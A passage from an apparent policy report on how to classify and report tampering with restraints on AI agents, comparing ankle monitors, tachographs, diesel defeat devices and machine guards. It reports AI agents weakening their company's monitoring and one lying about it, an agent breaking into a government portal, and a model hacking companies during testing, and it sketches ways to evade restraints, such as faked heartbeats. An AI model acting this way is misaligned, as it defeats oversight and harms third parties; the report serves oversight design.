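Johnston and Garcia describe a trade-off between missing real tampering and alleging tampering that never happened, and they consider the two errors about equally bad in most uses of seals. A law that recognised only "fault" and "tampering" would force a choice before the facts were known, and the operator, which usually makes the first report, would nearly always choose "fault". A law with five classes would allow for uncertainty.

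| Class | Evidence needed | Example from the purchasing company |
|---|---|---|
| Planned maintenance | Notice lodged beforehand with a start, an end and a responsible person; proof that the agent was stopped or under another restraint; an approved version running afterwards | The vendor installs an announced update on Sunday night |
| Fault | An identified cause that fits the timing, confirmed by a source other than the operator; no unexplained actions in the meantime | The cloud host confirms an outage that silenced every agent on the server |
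| Unexplained loss | The restraint or its records stopped, and nothing yet shows why | One agent's restraint is silent for 20 minutes |
| Suspected tampering | At least one specific sign of a deliberate act, such as a broken hash chain or a refused request to change the restraint | Six orders arrive from the agent during the silence |
| Confirmed tampering | Proof of what changed and which person, account or program changed it, from two independent sources or an admission; a fault ruled out | The host's records and the ordering system's both show that a manager's login disabled the check |

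An operator could abuse the maintenance class by announcing repairs whenever it wanted the agent to make an unchecked purchase. Advance notice is therefore not enough, and the operator also has to show that the agent wasn't working without a restraint. The notice must reach the outside body before the restraint stops, because an operator could write a convincing maintenance record afterwards.

A separate category for unexplained losses prevents the operator from calling an event a fault merely because nobody has proved tampering. A lorry's tachograph, which records driving time, also logs faults separately from attempted security breaches. The operator should have a deadline for finding the cause, after which the event stays on file as unexplained. One unexplained event means little, but if a company has ten times as many as others using the same restraint on the same cloud service, bad luck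 is unlikely to explain the difference.

Confirming that an agent tampered with a restraint shouldn't depend on the agent's intent. It would be enough to prove that the agent issued the command that weakened the restraint and that no authorised person had told it to.

The outside body should be able to reclassify an event as evidence arrives, adding each decision to the record without deleting earlier ones. Suppose the 20-minute silence first looks like a fault because the cloud host reports an outage. A week later, a supplier's invoice shows that an order was placed from the agent's second login during the outage, so someone used a real outage as cover. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who create their own cover by rattling a bank's windows every night until the police stop responding to the alarm. An attacker could do the same to a restraint by repeatedly cutting its network connection,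 and each interruption alone would look like a fault.

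## Reporting tampering to an outside body

If the purchasing agent's restraint stops sending signals for 20 minutes while six orders arrive from the agent, the duty would require a report of suspected tampering to an outside body. The report is useful only if someone with the power to respond reads it soon, which is harder if a thousand others arrive the same morning. Parole and probation services have dealt with this problem for years, because their ankle monitors send tamper alerts, many of them false.

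### Who sends the report, and what it contains

The restraint, its vendor or the operator could send the report. A restraint can send one within seconds, before anyone has had time to consider withholding it, but it may be unable to send anything once someone has disabled it. The program that receives its heartbeat signal should therefore send the report if the signal stops. A vendor can report for many customers at once, as interlock manufacturers do, but it would be reporting on companies that pay it, and sometimes on its own faulty update. The operator knows the most about what happened but also has the strongest reason not to report it.

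Because of these weaknesses, reporting could be split between software and the operator. The software would send a short notice to the outside body, the operator and the vendor at the same time, and the operator would follow it with a written account.

| | Automatic notice, within a minute | Operator's account, within three days |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The restraint went silent at 14:02 | The cause, with evidence for it |
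| Responsibility | The account or program that made the change, if the log shows it | The person behind the account, and whether they had permission |
| Agent's actions | Six orders since 14:02 | What the agent ordered and whom it affected |
| Current state | Whether the agent is still working | What the company has repaired |
| Records | The latest code from the log's hash chain | The log entries behind that code |

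The automatic notice contains few facts and may be a false alarm. The written account explains more, but its author has had time to consider the consequences of each sentence. It may also rely on the agent's own account of what it did, which is poor evidence. One of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's monitoring in October 2026 wrongly denied doing so. Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) summarises their policy memo for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group. It argues that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, have an incentive to mislead investigators, and that science has no reliable way to minimise the problem.

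A fixed list of what a report must contain would also prevent some arguments about whether a company has reported enough. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient, according to Fischer and Presta.

### What companies did when they could choose

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal test. When it could not get the figures, it broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

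Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the agent's first access 84 days before that email.

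OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Checking facts takes some time, but OpenAI could have sent the agency a two-line warning in August and the details in September.

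The disclosure email's wording was also unclear. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* quotes the email's opening, which announces "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". A busy reader could take that for a routine tip about a flaw in a website.

The government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. They opened OpenAI's email almost 36 hours after it arrived, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. They rated the incident's impact "low". The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of it until 19 September, nine days after the email. Staff would have taken just as long to open an automatic notice sent to the same inbox.

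Google used its discretion differently. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Both disclosures concerned break-ins at other organisations, not attempts to disable a restraint on the agent. They are good evidence of how companies behave when they can choose when and to whom they report, but not of how many tampering reports a duty would produce. Automatic reporting might not have helped in the Medicare case, because a system can't report a break-in it hasn't detected, and OpenAI discovered the June one only through a later review of old runs.

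### How many reports would be false

Suppose a country has a million agents, and there are 100 real attempts to tamper with their restraints in a typical month. The restraints detect 90% of the attempts, and one agent in a thousand sends a false report each month.

The outside body then receives 100 × 0.9 = 90 true reports and about 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false ones. Only 8% of the 1,090 reports concern real tampering. If each report takes two hours to investigate, the body needs about 14 full-time investigators.

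A further automatic check can help by testing each alarm against other evidence before anyone investigates. In the table, this check discards ten of the 90 true reports, and the result depends on how many false alarms it removes.

| | True reports | False reports | Share that are true | Real attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| Check removes 90% of false alarms | 80 | 100 | 44% | 20 |
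| Check removes 99% of false alarms | 80 | 10 | 89% | 20 |

In the last row, the false-alarm rate is 0.001% and the investigators' work falls from 2,180 hours a month to 180, but the body misses 20 real attempts instead of 10. It could catch some of them by keeping the discarded alarms on file and looking for repeats from the same company.

The check has to use different evidence from the original alarm, such as the ordering system's records. Querying the restraint's own server again would achieve little, because an outage that caused the false alarm would probably also affect the new result.

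These figures are assumptions. If there were only ten real attempts a month, even the best check in the table would leave 18 reports, of which 8 would be true. The starting false-alarm rate of 0.1% a month would also be hard to meet. It allows each agent one false alarm in about 83 years, but a restraint on a poor network might lose several heartbeats in a row every day, so the body could not treat every lost signal as a tampering report.

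### What ankle monitors show

Ankle monitors send an alert if the wearer cuts the strap, opens the device or goes somewhere forbidden, but they can also send false alerts.

The clearest count of false tamper alerts comes from a Canadian pilot in 2008–2009 with 46 offenders on conditional release. Olotu, Beaupré and colleagues traced the cause of each alert in *Electronic Monitoring Program Pilot* (2009). One of the 19 strap alerts was real; that offender had absconded. Of the others, six came from the wearer's ordinary activities, such as knocking the device at work, five from faulty hardware, three from poor fitting and four from a mixture of causes. All seven alerts about tampering with the device itself were false, and four of them were caused by one man's job. So one of the 26 tamper alerts was real, about 4%. The pilot is far too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that the 8%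 in the calculation is not absurdly pessimistic.

California's experience suggests that the calculation underestimates the number of alerts. Jannetta, Myers and colleagues (2007) found in *Report on the Results of the CDCR Two-Piece GPS System Field Test* that the state's standard monitors produced 0.61 strap alerts a day for every 20 parolees, often because the strap had worn out. That is about 0.9 alerts per parolee per month, some 900 times the false-alarm rate assumed for agents. Updates, expired certificates and crashed servers could cause similar false alarms in software.

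Large programmes receive a great many alerts. The Massachusetts State Auditor's *Office of the Commissioner of Probation* (2021) counts 958,384 GPS alerts in two years, of which 392,971 fell into the two more serious of three tiers. These two tiers include missed curfews and entry into forbidden areas as well as suspected tampering. Even top-tier alerts can have innocent causes. A strap alert may mean only that staff have fitted a new device, according to *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts*, an appendix to the audit. The auditor checked a random sample of 60 serious alerts and concluded that staff were following the required steps, but did not measure how many alerts were false.

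Elsewhere, the volume of alerts overwhelmed the staff. In California, a typical parole agent spent 44% of the working week reviewing parolees' movements on a computer and 12% in the field, according to Associated Press' *Parole alerts drop as state refines GPS ankle bracelet tracking*. Colorado's 212 parole officers had to follow up about 15,000 alerts a month, or 71 each, Newser's *With 100K Ankle Bracelets, Alarms Often Unheard* reports. When Colorado parolee Evan Ebel tampered with his bracelet, nobody checked the alarm for five days. By the time the authorities issued a warrant, he had killed two people, including the head of the state's prison system. In Syracuse, New York, 46 tamper alarms preceded the crimes of David Renz, who removed his bracelet before committing murder, according to a column in Corrections1.

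Such cases show that a true tamper alert can sit unread in a queue. They attract attention because they ended in murder, so they can't show how often an ignored alert leads to harm. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gaylene Armstrong*, which summarizes a criminologist's research on sex offenders on probation, reports that faulty alerts took up a disproportionate share of officers' time, while true violations were more likely to involve tampering. This is a reason to put tamper alerts in a separate queue from alerts about lost signals and low batteries.

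### What reduced the load

California's alerts fell from 1,520,591 in 2009–10 to 743,544 in 2011–12, and strap alerts fell by 74%, from 355,936 to 92,174. According to the Associated Press, around this time the vendor reprogrammed the bracelets, the state moved from two vendors to one, and parole agents became able to switch off a strap alarm while they investigated it. Some of these changes came too late to explain much of the fall.

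Switching off an alarm during an investigation stops one worn strap from generating dozens of alerts, but it could also hide a parolee who cuts the strap in the meantime. California's remaining vendor did not track alerts for tampering with the device, which reduces the count but also misses any real attempts. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how well a system works. In the California field test, the parole service rejected one vendor's equipment because a parolee could take off the ankle cuff without setting off the alarm, a fault that might also have kept the number of alerts low.

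A short grace period can also help. Some monitors in the field test came in two pieces, an ankle cuff and a tracking unit the parolee had to carry. One vendor's system waited five minutes before reporting that the pieces were apart, and it sent 1.74 such alerts a day per 20 parolees. Another vendor's system had no grace period and sent 5.91. Jannetta and colleagues attribute only part of the difference to the grace period, because the second system also had trouble keeping the two pieces synchronised. Five minutes would be too long for an agent taking two actions a second, unless the agent had to stop during that time.

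Staff in Canada and Massachusetts reduced the number of serious responses by contacting the wearer first. In the Canadian pilot, the 19 strap alerts led to only one warrant, presumably for the man who had absconded. This took a lot of phone calls, and four of the nine offenders Olotu and colleagues interviewed said the centre contacted them more than 30 times a month, mostly about charging the battery. An outside body could also start by calling the operator, but the operator may be the one who tampered, so the body would need to check the answer with the cloud host or the agent's suppliers.

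### Who decides, and how the company can answer

When an alert comes in outside court hours in Massachusetts, an employee tries to reach the wearer and checks the file for an innocent explanation, such as a medical appointment. If that fails, the case goes to a supervisor and, where necessary, to a unit of senior probation officers who can issue a warrant. The unit receives the wearer's alert history and all communications about the case. The next working day, it follows up with the probation officers in the relevant court.

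The outside body could use similar steps. Software would make the further check and sort the reports, and a duty officer would look at the urgent ones at any hour. The officer could demand records from the operator and from companies that host the agent or trade with it. If the agent was still working without a restraint and could do serious harm, the officer could order the operator to stop it or, where people's safety depends on the equipment, to hand over to a fallback. Giving the body a button that stops agents remotely would be unwise, because an attacker who could forge tampering reports might then shut down other people's businesses.

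Any penalty should wait until the operator has seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. Two cases from ankle monitoring suggest why. In the California test, one man had his parole revoked after ten alerts in 30 days that he was apart from his tracking unit. The staff running the test could not always tell whether a parolee had forgotten the unit or was trying to avoid supervision. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, a defence lawyer said a judge sent her client back to jail without viewing videos that showed him at home at the time of the alleged violations. WTTW News' *Designed to Reduce Cook County Jail Population, Electronic Monitoring System* reports her account, and the judge could not comment. These individual cases don't show how often sanctions are wrongful.

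Judges in Cook County now decide what happens after a major violation of electronic monitoring. Chicago Appleseed, a group that campaigns for court reform, objected in its *Cook County Electronic Monitoring Review* that the sheriff's staff could send people back to jail without a judge's order. Under the new procedure, probation staff first rule out a device fault or an emergency, then report a major violation to the court by the next business day (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2026). A related Illinois reform requires proof of intent before a court can convict someone of escape. According to Chicago Appleseed's *The Impact of the Pretrial Fairness Act on Electronic Monitoring*, this reduced the number of charges and let people dispute false alerts without going straight to jail.

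The outside body could confirm tampering from an AI agent's commands alone, but punishing a manager for it should require proof that the manager meant to disable the check. The operator should get the same records as the investigator, and someone who did not run the investigation should decide the penalty.

The threshold for counting a case also affects the statistics. Cook County used to ignore absences of less than 48 hours and now counts any absence of three hours or more as a major violation. The number of people listed as absent then rose, although the court said the total number of alarms did not. A witness told Canada's parliament that "there are no false alerts", only some that are more interesting than others (openparliament.ca, 2012). If the outside body published figures for tampering by AI agents, it would have to say exactly what it had counted.

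### Confidentiality and the incentive to stop looking

The outside body needs to find out whether someone disabled the restraint, which rarely requires knowing what the company buys or at what price. The automatic notice can leave out the orders, since the body can use the code from the hash chain to check the full records later. The notice can also identify an employee by account number, and the body can ask for the name later if it has a reason to.

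Riley (2026) reports that Washington State's attorney general has recommended requiring businesses to tell residents when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to their personal data. A confidentiality rule for tampering reports would need an exception for these notices.

One good reason to delay publication is that a detailed account of how an agent got past a restraint could help someone repeat it before the vendor has fixed the flaw. OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", and Tom's Hardware gives security as the reason. This justifies a delay in telling the public, but not in telling the owner of the affected system, who is the person able to fix it.

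The body that receives a report may also prefer not to publish it. In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief told the minister's office that he would try to get OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A law could require the outside body to publish at least a summary by a set date, with an extension only while the flaw remains unfixed.

Companies will report more honestly if reporting harms them less than concealment would. The law could reduce the penalty for an operator that reports promptly and bar the outside body from using the operator's written account as its only proof. Full immunity would go too far, because an operator could then disable the restraint, make a profitable purchase, report itself and keep the money. Employees who report their employer would need protection from dismissal.

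A duty to report tampering only after discovering it gives a company an incentive not to look. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review that covered billions of test and training runs. Without that review, it would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided a public apology. Automatic notices weaken this incentive, but a vendor could still make its detector less sensitive, which its customers would probably welcome.

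An operator that has reported no tampering in two years may have a very good system or a broken one. The outside body could check by staging tampering attempts of its own, with safeguards against real harm. If it tried to disable 100 restraints of the same make and received 90 reports, it could estimate the detection rate at 90%. It should penalise operators for failing to report these attempts, not for sending many reports.

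### Small and locally run agents

A shop that runs a purchasing agent on its own computer has no security team to write reports, as OpenAI does. Matias and Zhang say that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that developers had designed half of the downloaded agents to work in unconstrained environments. Matias and Zhang criticise New York's new AI law for choosing which models to cover by the money and computing power spent on training them. An agent built on a small model can still make payments, so they would judge an agent's risk by its autonomy, tools and setting.

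Many small agents use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model usually can't see what happens on the shop's computer, so it can't report tampering there. To address this, Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from the whole chain of companies involved in deployment. For the shop, these might include the restraint's vendor, the marketplace that distributed the agent and the bank that handles its payments. The bank could notice payments that the restraint had never approved, even though it would not see the restraint fail.

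A single national desk, perhaps within an existing cybersecurity agency, could receive these reports and forward each one to the right regulator. The owner of a small shop is unlikely to know which regulator deals with AI agents. Even in the Australian government, the agency that received OpenAI's email had not contacted the AI Safety Institute until a minister's office asked about it. The desk would have to be easy to use. Matias and Zhang warn that New York's law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and they recommend systems that reduce the burden of doing so. They also call for strong rules on conflicts of interest, which would be a reason not to let a restraint vendor run the desk.

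Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the restraint, so there is no tampering to report. Matias and Zhang cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The authorities would have to learn of such an agent from its victims or from the companies that run the networks it crosses.

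## Evidence from lorries, diesel engines and factory machines

A company that runs a purchasing agent can save time by bypassing the restraint. Hauliers, diesel owners and factory managers have faced a similar temptation for decades, because the law makes them keep devices that slow them down or cost them money. They are more like the operators of AI agents than drivers with an ignition interlock are, since most are ordinary businesses that have not been convicted of an offence.

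Two of the devices, the European tachograph and the American electronic logging device, only record what a lorry driver does. Diesel emissions controls and factory machine guards are closer to a restraint, because the controls limit what leaves the exhaust pipe and the guards stop the machine when someone opens them.

### Tachographs

EU law limits how long lorry drivers may drive without a rest, and a tachograph in the cab records their hours. A haulier that ignores the limits can deliver sooner or employ fewer drivers. *Manipulating Tachographs On the Rise*, by ROADPOL, a network of European traffic police, suggests that competitive pressure may explain tachograph fraud and that hauliers may gain a lot of money from it.

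A driver might interfere with the lorry's motion sensor so that the tachograph records a rest while he is driving. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS Consultants' *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), written for the European Commission, explains how newer tachographs can detect this. The smart tachograph, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019, also has a satellite receiver. If the receiver shows the lorry moving while the sensor shows it standing still, the tachograph records an event. To avoid this, the driver would have to falsify both signals consistently. A second version, compulsory in new lorries since August 2023, can also check that the satellite signal is genuine, although the first units went into use before the service needed for this check was ready.

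Smart tachographs also have a short-range radio link, specified in *Appendix 14 Remote Communication Function*, that lets officers read data from passing vehicles. The data cover events in the previous ten days. The first version sends 19 items, including whether anyone drove without a valid card, how often the power failed, whether a sensor is faulty and when the latest attempted security breach began. The second version adds six items about position and driving time.

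Some of these items could point to either tampering or a fault. The power might fail, for example, because a driver pulled a fuse or because a cable came loose. Officers therefore use the signal only to choose which lorries to stop, and look for the cause during the inspection. A false alarm may delay the haulier, but EU law bars automatic fines based on the signal. Officers must also delete the data within three hours unless the data suggest manipulation or misuse.

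The system works only where officers have equipment to read the signal. EU countries had until 18 August 2024 to provide it, but Trans.iNFO's *EU-wide remote tachograph implementation delayed in some countries* reports that Hungary's police had none and that Lithuania's inspectorate expected its readers the following year. Only vehicles in international transport have to replace older tachographs, so a lorry that never leaves its own country may still have one that sends no signal.

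Good figures on tachograph manipulation are scarce. The European Commission (2011) estimated that around 45,000 vehicles were in breach of tachograph rules at any time, but that figure is old and includes every kind of breach. In one week of checks during the Covid-19 pandemic, ROADPOL's members found 72,451 violations and stopped 1,889 vehicles from continuing their journeys. Its reported violation rate of 26.93% covers problems with vehicles and loads as well as tachographs.

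Better targeting will make such figures harder to interpret. If officers use the signal to pick out suspicious lorries, the share of stopped lorries with a violation should rise even if manipulation is no more common. To find out whether the signal reduces tampering, the authorities would also need to inspect some lorries at random and compare the results over several years. An outside body that investigated only suspicious AI agents would have the same difficulty estimating how many operators tamper.

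### Electronic logging devices

The American equivalent of the tachograph is the electronic logging device (ELD). According to the California Trucking Association's *FMCSA Streamlines Vetting Process for Electronic Logging Devices Used by Truckers* (2025), most commercial drivers must use an ELD, with limited exceptions for short-haul work and older vehicles. Vendors certify that their own devices meet the rules, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) keeps a public list of registered devices.

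When vendors certify their own devices, a haulier that wants to fake its drivers' hours may not need to tamper with a device if it can buy one that makes records easy to change. Vendors can gain from selling such devices, because some customers will prefer them. *FMCSA Cracks Down on Fraudulent ELDs With New Vetting System* (Lockridge, 2025) describes rising complaints about faked driver logs and unscrupulous vendors.

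FMCSA can revoke a device's registration. FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) counts 34 revocations by 8 December 2025, up from 21 in 2024. FMCSA (2025) removed another four on 30 December for failing to meet the minimum requirements. The counts vary between outlets, and none measures how many drivers faked their hours. A device may fail for technical reasons without fraud, and a regulator that checks more closely will revoke more devices even if they are no worse.

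Revocation also didn't always keep a device off the list. Transport Topics' *FMCSA Toughens ELD Certification Process* reports that, according to the agency, self-certification had let vendors register non-compliant devices and re-register revoked ones.

On 1 December 2025 FMCSA announced what it called a complete overhaul. CDLLife (2025) describes the new vetting process. The agency first checks the vendor's contact details, the technical specifications and pictures of the device. It then compares the application with its lists of active, inactive, revoked and pending devices, which should make it harder to bring back a revoked device under a new name. Finally, it sorts applications into categories, including approval.

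These checks can expose a false identity or an incomplete application, but they don't require an independent laboratory to test whether drivers can alter the log. Wiseman (2025), in *FMCSA to tighten ELD self-certification process*, contrasts the new system with Canada's, which requires certification by a third party. Comparing faked logs in the two countries would help show whether outside testing works better. FMCSA gave no timetable when it announced the change.

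Hauliers who bought a revoked device have to replace it, even if they bought it in good faith. CDLLife's *FMCSA knocks four ELDs off list of approved devices* (2025) reports that after the 30 December revocations, drivers were to return to paper logs, and the agency advised officers to wait 60 days before citing drivers for using the revoked devices. From 1 March 2026, officers could take a driver off the road for still using one. The law firm Amundsen Davis, in *FMCSA Set to Strengthen ELD Certification Process* (2025), expects better vetting to reduce these costs and disruptions, but says the policy may also create new litigation.

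If a regulator withdrew approval from a restraint for AI agents, every operator using it would similarly need time to replace it. Those operators should not run their agents unrestrained for 60 days. In the meantime, the purchasing company could have a person approve each order, which would be slow but would serve the same purpose as the paper log.

### Diesel emissions controls

The US Clean Air Act prohibits people from removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls. It also prohibits making, selling or installing parts if one of their principal effects is to defeat those controls. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks*, a 2020 report from the Environmental Protection Agency, says that some owners remove the controls to avoid the cost and time of maintaining them, while others want more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck.

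The usual tool is a "tune", a software file that reprograms the engine. A "delete tune" lets a truck run with its filters and catalysts removed and overrides the diagnostic system so that the "check engine" light stays off. The same file therefore disables both the restraint and its alarm. For a purchasing agent, the equivalent would be a program that stopped checking orders but kept sending a normal heartbeat.

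The EPA estimated that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in about ten years, roughly 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with such controls. The effect on air quality was equivalent to adding more than nine million compliant trucks to the roads, or about 16 for each altered truck. A minority of tamperers can undo much of a rule's benefit when each one does that much damage.

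EPA based this estimate on sales records from 26 companies, counting each delete tune or tuner as one truck. That is a reasonable assumption, because makers generally lock the software to one vehicle. But EPA says the result is not an estimate of tampering nationwide. It omits companies outside the investigations and trucks whose owners altered the software but left the hardware in place, so the true total is probably higher, even if some buyers never used what they bought. The 15% is also not a good guide to other vehicles, since EPA chose these heavier pickups partly because tampering seemed especially common among them.

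Estimates in Europe are even less certain. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) reports that between 1% and 45% of vehicles have defective emissions equipment or exceed the limits, depending on the country and how it checks them. This range includes ordinary faults as well as tampering, and EU law has no test for manipulated particulate filters or nitrogen oxide controls. Without an agreed test, a regulator can't distinguish a country with little tampering from one that has hardly checked for it.

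American enforcement concentrates on the companies that make and sell the devices. In the few years to November 2020, EPA resolved more than 70 civil cases covering more than a million defeat devices. One set of settlements involved three companies in the north-western United States whose products caused at least 49 million pounds of excess emissions (EPA 2020). A single case against a seller can cover thousands of trucks, which would take far longer to inspect one by one. But EPA says that some sellers operate secretively and that their business records don't show everything they do. The number of cases measures the agency's activity, so it can't establish whether owners tampered less.

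#### When the manufacturer builds the evasion

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and to pollute more in ordinary driving, without giving its customers a choice. The cars passed their tests, and the deception was discovered after researchers measured exhaust on the road. According to FindLaw, it cost the company $14.7 billion to settle claims and a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

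According to the EPA, the American engine maker Cummins also installed illegal defeat devices in more than 600,000 RAM pickup trucks, so the owners did not need to buy or install anything. Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion, or about $2,800 a truck, a record civil penalty under the Clean Air Act. It must also repair at least 85% of the trucks within three years or pay more.

The single manufacturer thus put defeat devices in more trucks than EPA had traced to its 26 companies. The two totals don't represent equal harm, because EPA's earlier count covered only trucks with their controls completely removed. Still, one vendor's decision can affect a very large number of trucks. FindLaw points out that the authorities had one target in the Volkswagen case, while many companies are involved in the trade in delete tunes. A regulator may therefore find it easier to punish one cheating vendor than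 thousands of operators, but only after someone has noticed the cheating.

#### Engines that lose power

Some diesel engines lose power after a fault in the emissions system, which pushes the owner to repair it. But the owner may be far from a garage, and a failed sensor can trigger the power cut even when the emissions controls are working. Farmers and lorry drivers complained about sudden losses of power, and the EPA began relaxing the power-cut requirement in 2025.

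A rule of this kind can have opposite effects on tampering. It makes a broken control hard to ignore, so fewer owners should put off the repair. But it also gives owners who have lost a day's work to a bad sensor a reason to remove the system. EPA's 2020 report lists the cost and time of maintenance as a motive, but doesn't give the number of owners who acted after their engine's power was cut. It would take figures from before and after the change to show which effect is stronger. The same problem would arise if a faulty restraint kept slowing an AI agent down while it carried out harmless orders.

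### Machine guards

A guard on a factory machine keeps hands and clothing away from moving parts, and an interlock stops the machine if someone opens the guard. EU rules require manufacturers to design protective devices that users can't easily bypass. Workers often bypass them anyway, for instance by bridging the interlock switch so that the machine runs with the guard open.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed safety experts and studied individual machines for Germany's accident insurers to find out how often people there bypassed such devices and why. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, still described this as the only systematic study of the subject.

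#### The 37% figure

The best-known figure is an estimate that about 37% of protective devices are defeated, permanently or for some tasks. According to the full report, from the insurers' association DGUV, nobody counted the devices, and the figure is the average estimate of 940 people who filled in a short questionnaire. About 65% of them were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other people attending training courses. The companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate of just under a third.

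Later accounts made the figure sound firmer. *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, says the study "has shown" that around 37% of devices are defeated. In an English press release, DGUV says that "at least 37%" of all stationary industrial machines are affected, although the survey asked about protective devices in metalworking.

The same respondents attributed nearly a quarter of all workplace accidents to tampering, which looks too high. Germany recorded at least 135,000 machine accidents a year in the late 1990s, and a quarter of those alone would be about 34,000. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) puts injuries from tampering at roughly 10,000 a year. That number is also an estimate and comes from a later period, but the gap is a reason to treat the 37% figure with caution.

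Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers ran another survey, this time across all industries. In DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, 839 respondents estimated on average that people tampered with 27.2% of machines, including 10% where the guard was always disabled. About 57% thought tampering had decreased over the previous decade, and 18.5% thought it had increased. Tampering may well have decreased, but the drop from 37% in the first survey to 27% in the second isn't good evidence of this. The first survey asked about devices in metalworking, while the second asked about machines in any industry and recruited partly through social media. The second survey's figure for the wood and metal trades was 29.6%.

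#### Why workers defeat guards

The evidence on motives is better, because inspectors also examined 202 cases of tampering and, where possible, asked the machine operators about them. The most common answer, given 23% of the time, was that defeating the guard made the work faster. Others wanted to watch the process or clear a blockage more easily. In just over 9% of cases, operators said the job required tampering.

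Operators often had a good reason to defeat the guards. Among machines whose guards people had defeated for automatic running or setting up, about 30–40% offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. For example, a machinist who has to watch a tool while adjusting it can't see it through a closed steel door. The later survey found the same pattern. Of its respondents, 63% named finding and repairing faults among the tasks for which people most often tamper, and 52% named set-up.

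Defeating a guard took an average of 12 minutes, and in about three-quarters of cases nobody had to make or buy a tool. Respondents thought that people could quickly undo 90% of the changes, which would make them easy to hide from an inspector. However, in 69% of cases where the operator had defeated a guard for a particular task, it stayed defeated during automatic running, so an exception for one job had become the normal way to work.

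The operators also considered tampering less dangerous than inspectors and safety specialists did. On a scale from 1 to 6, the operators rated the danger at 2.53 on average and the experts rated it at 4.23. Long experience without an accident had probably reassured the operators. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on the 202 machines, though according to the report, tampering was not necessarily the only cause.

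These cases are not a representative sample of tampering, because inspectors recorded what they noticed or what employees showed them. A removed switch was therefore more likely to be recorded than a change in the software. This matters for AI agents because someone walking through the office would not see most tampering.

#### Managers and manufacturers

The company tolerated the tampering in nearly 60% of the 202 cases, and in about 14% it expected machine operators to do it. The later survey compared workplaces where a manager had tolerated tampering at least once with workplaces where none had. An estimated 33% of machines were affected in the first group and 22.9% in the second. Tampering had caused accidents in 36.8% of workplaces in the first group and 17.9% in the second.

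This fits the idea that managers set the standard but doesn't prove it. The same person reported the tampering, the accidents and the manager's attitude, and someone who knows a factory well will tend to know more about all three. Badly designed machines might also lead to both more tampering and more tolerant managers, because production would stop if nobody tampered.

Manufacturers sometimes helped customers defeat the guards. In 19 of the 202 cases, their installation or maintenance staff had shown customers how, and in ten cases the machine came with the means, such as a key or code. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents said a manufacturer's employees had tampered with a guard at a workplace they knew, often while installing or testing a machine.

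#### Designing out the motive

KAN recommends that designers first remove the reasons for defeating a guard, then make the guard harder to defeat, and finally have the machine detect attempts. For example, a machine might have a set-up mode that lets the machinist see the tool safely. Coded switches would then stop him from using a spare part to make an open door register as closed, and the control system could flag a long shift in which the door never appeared to open.

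The international standard for guard interlocks, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), takes a similar approach. It has a clause called "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and an annex on motivation. According to ISO's summary, it also gives guidance on limiting reasonably foreseeable ways to defeat an interlock. A determined engineer may still be able to defeat one, but most of the German cases did not require that much effort.

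People seem to defeat safety devices less often when the devices are convenient to work with. One example is the light curtain, a beam that stops the machine when someone reaches through it. In the later survey, 14.9% of respondents said that people often or constantly defeated light curtains and similar devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as doors. The insurers explain that light curtains and similar devices usually get in the way less. They may also be harder to defeat, so convenience may not explain the whole difference.

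### Comparing the four regimes

| | Tachograph (EU) | Logging device (US) | Diesel controls (US) | Machine guards (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Records hours | Records hours | Limits pollution | Keeps people from moving parts |
| Who gains from tampering | Hauliers and drivers | Hauliers, drivers and lax vendors | Owners, sellers of defeat devices, some manufacturers | Machine operators and employers |
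| How common it is | No reliable rate | No reliable rate | About 15% of one group of trucks, from sales records | 37% of devices in 2006; 27% of machines in 2020–2022; both experts' estimates |
| How it comes to light | Recorded events, roadside signal, inspection | Complaints and reviews of devices | Sellers' records and emissions tests | Workplace visits and surveys |
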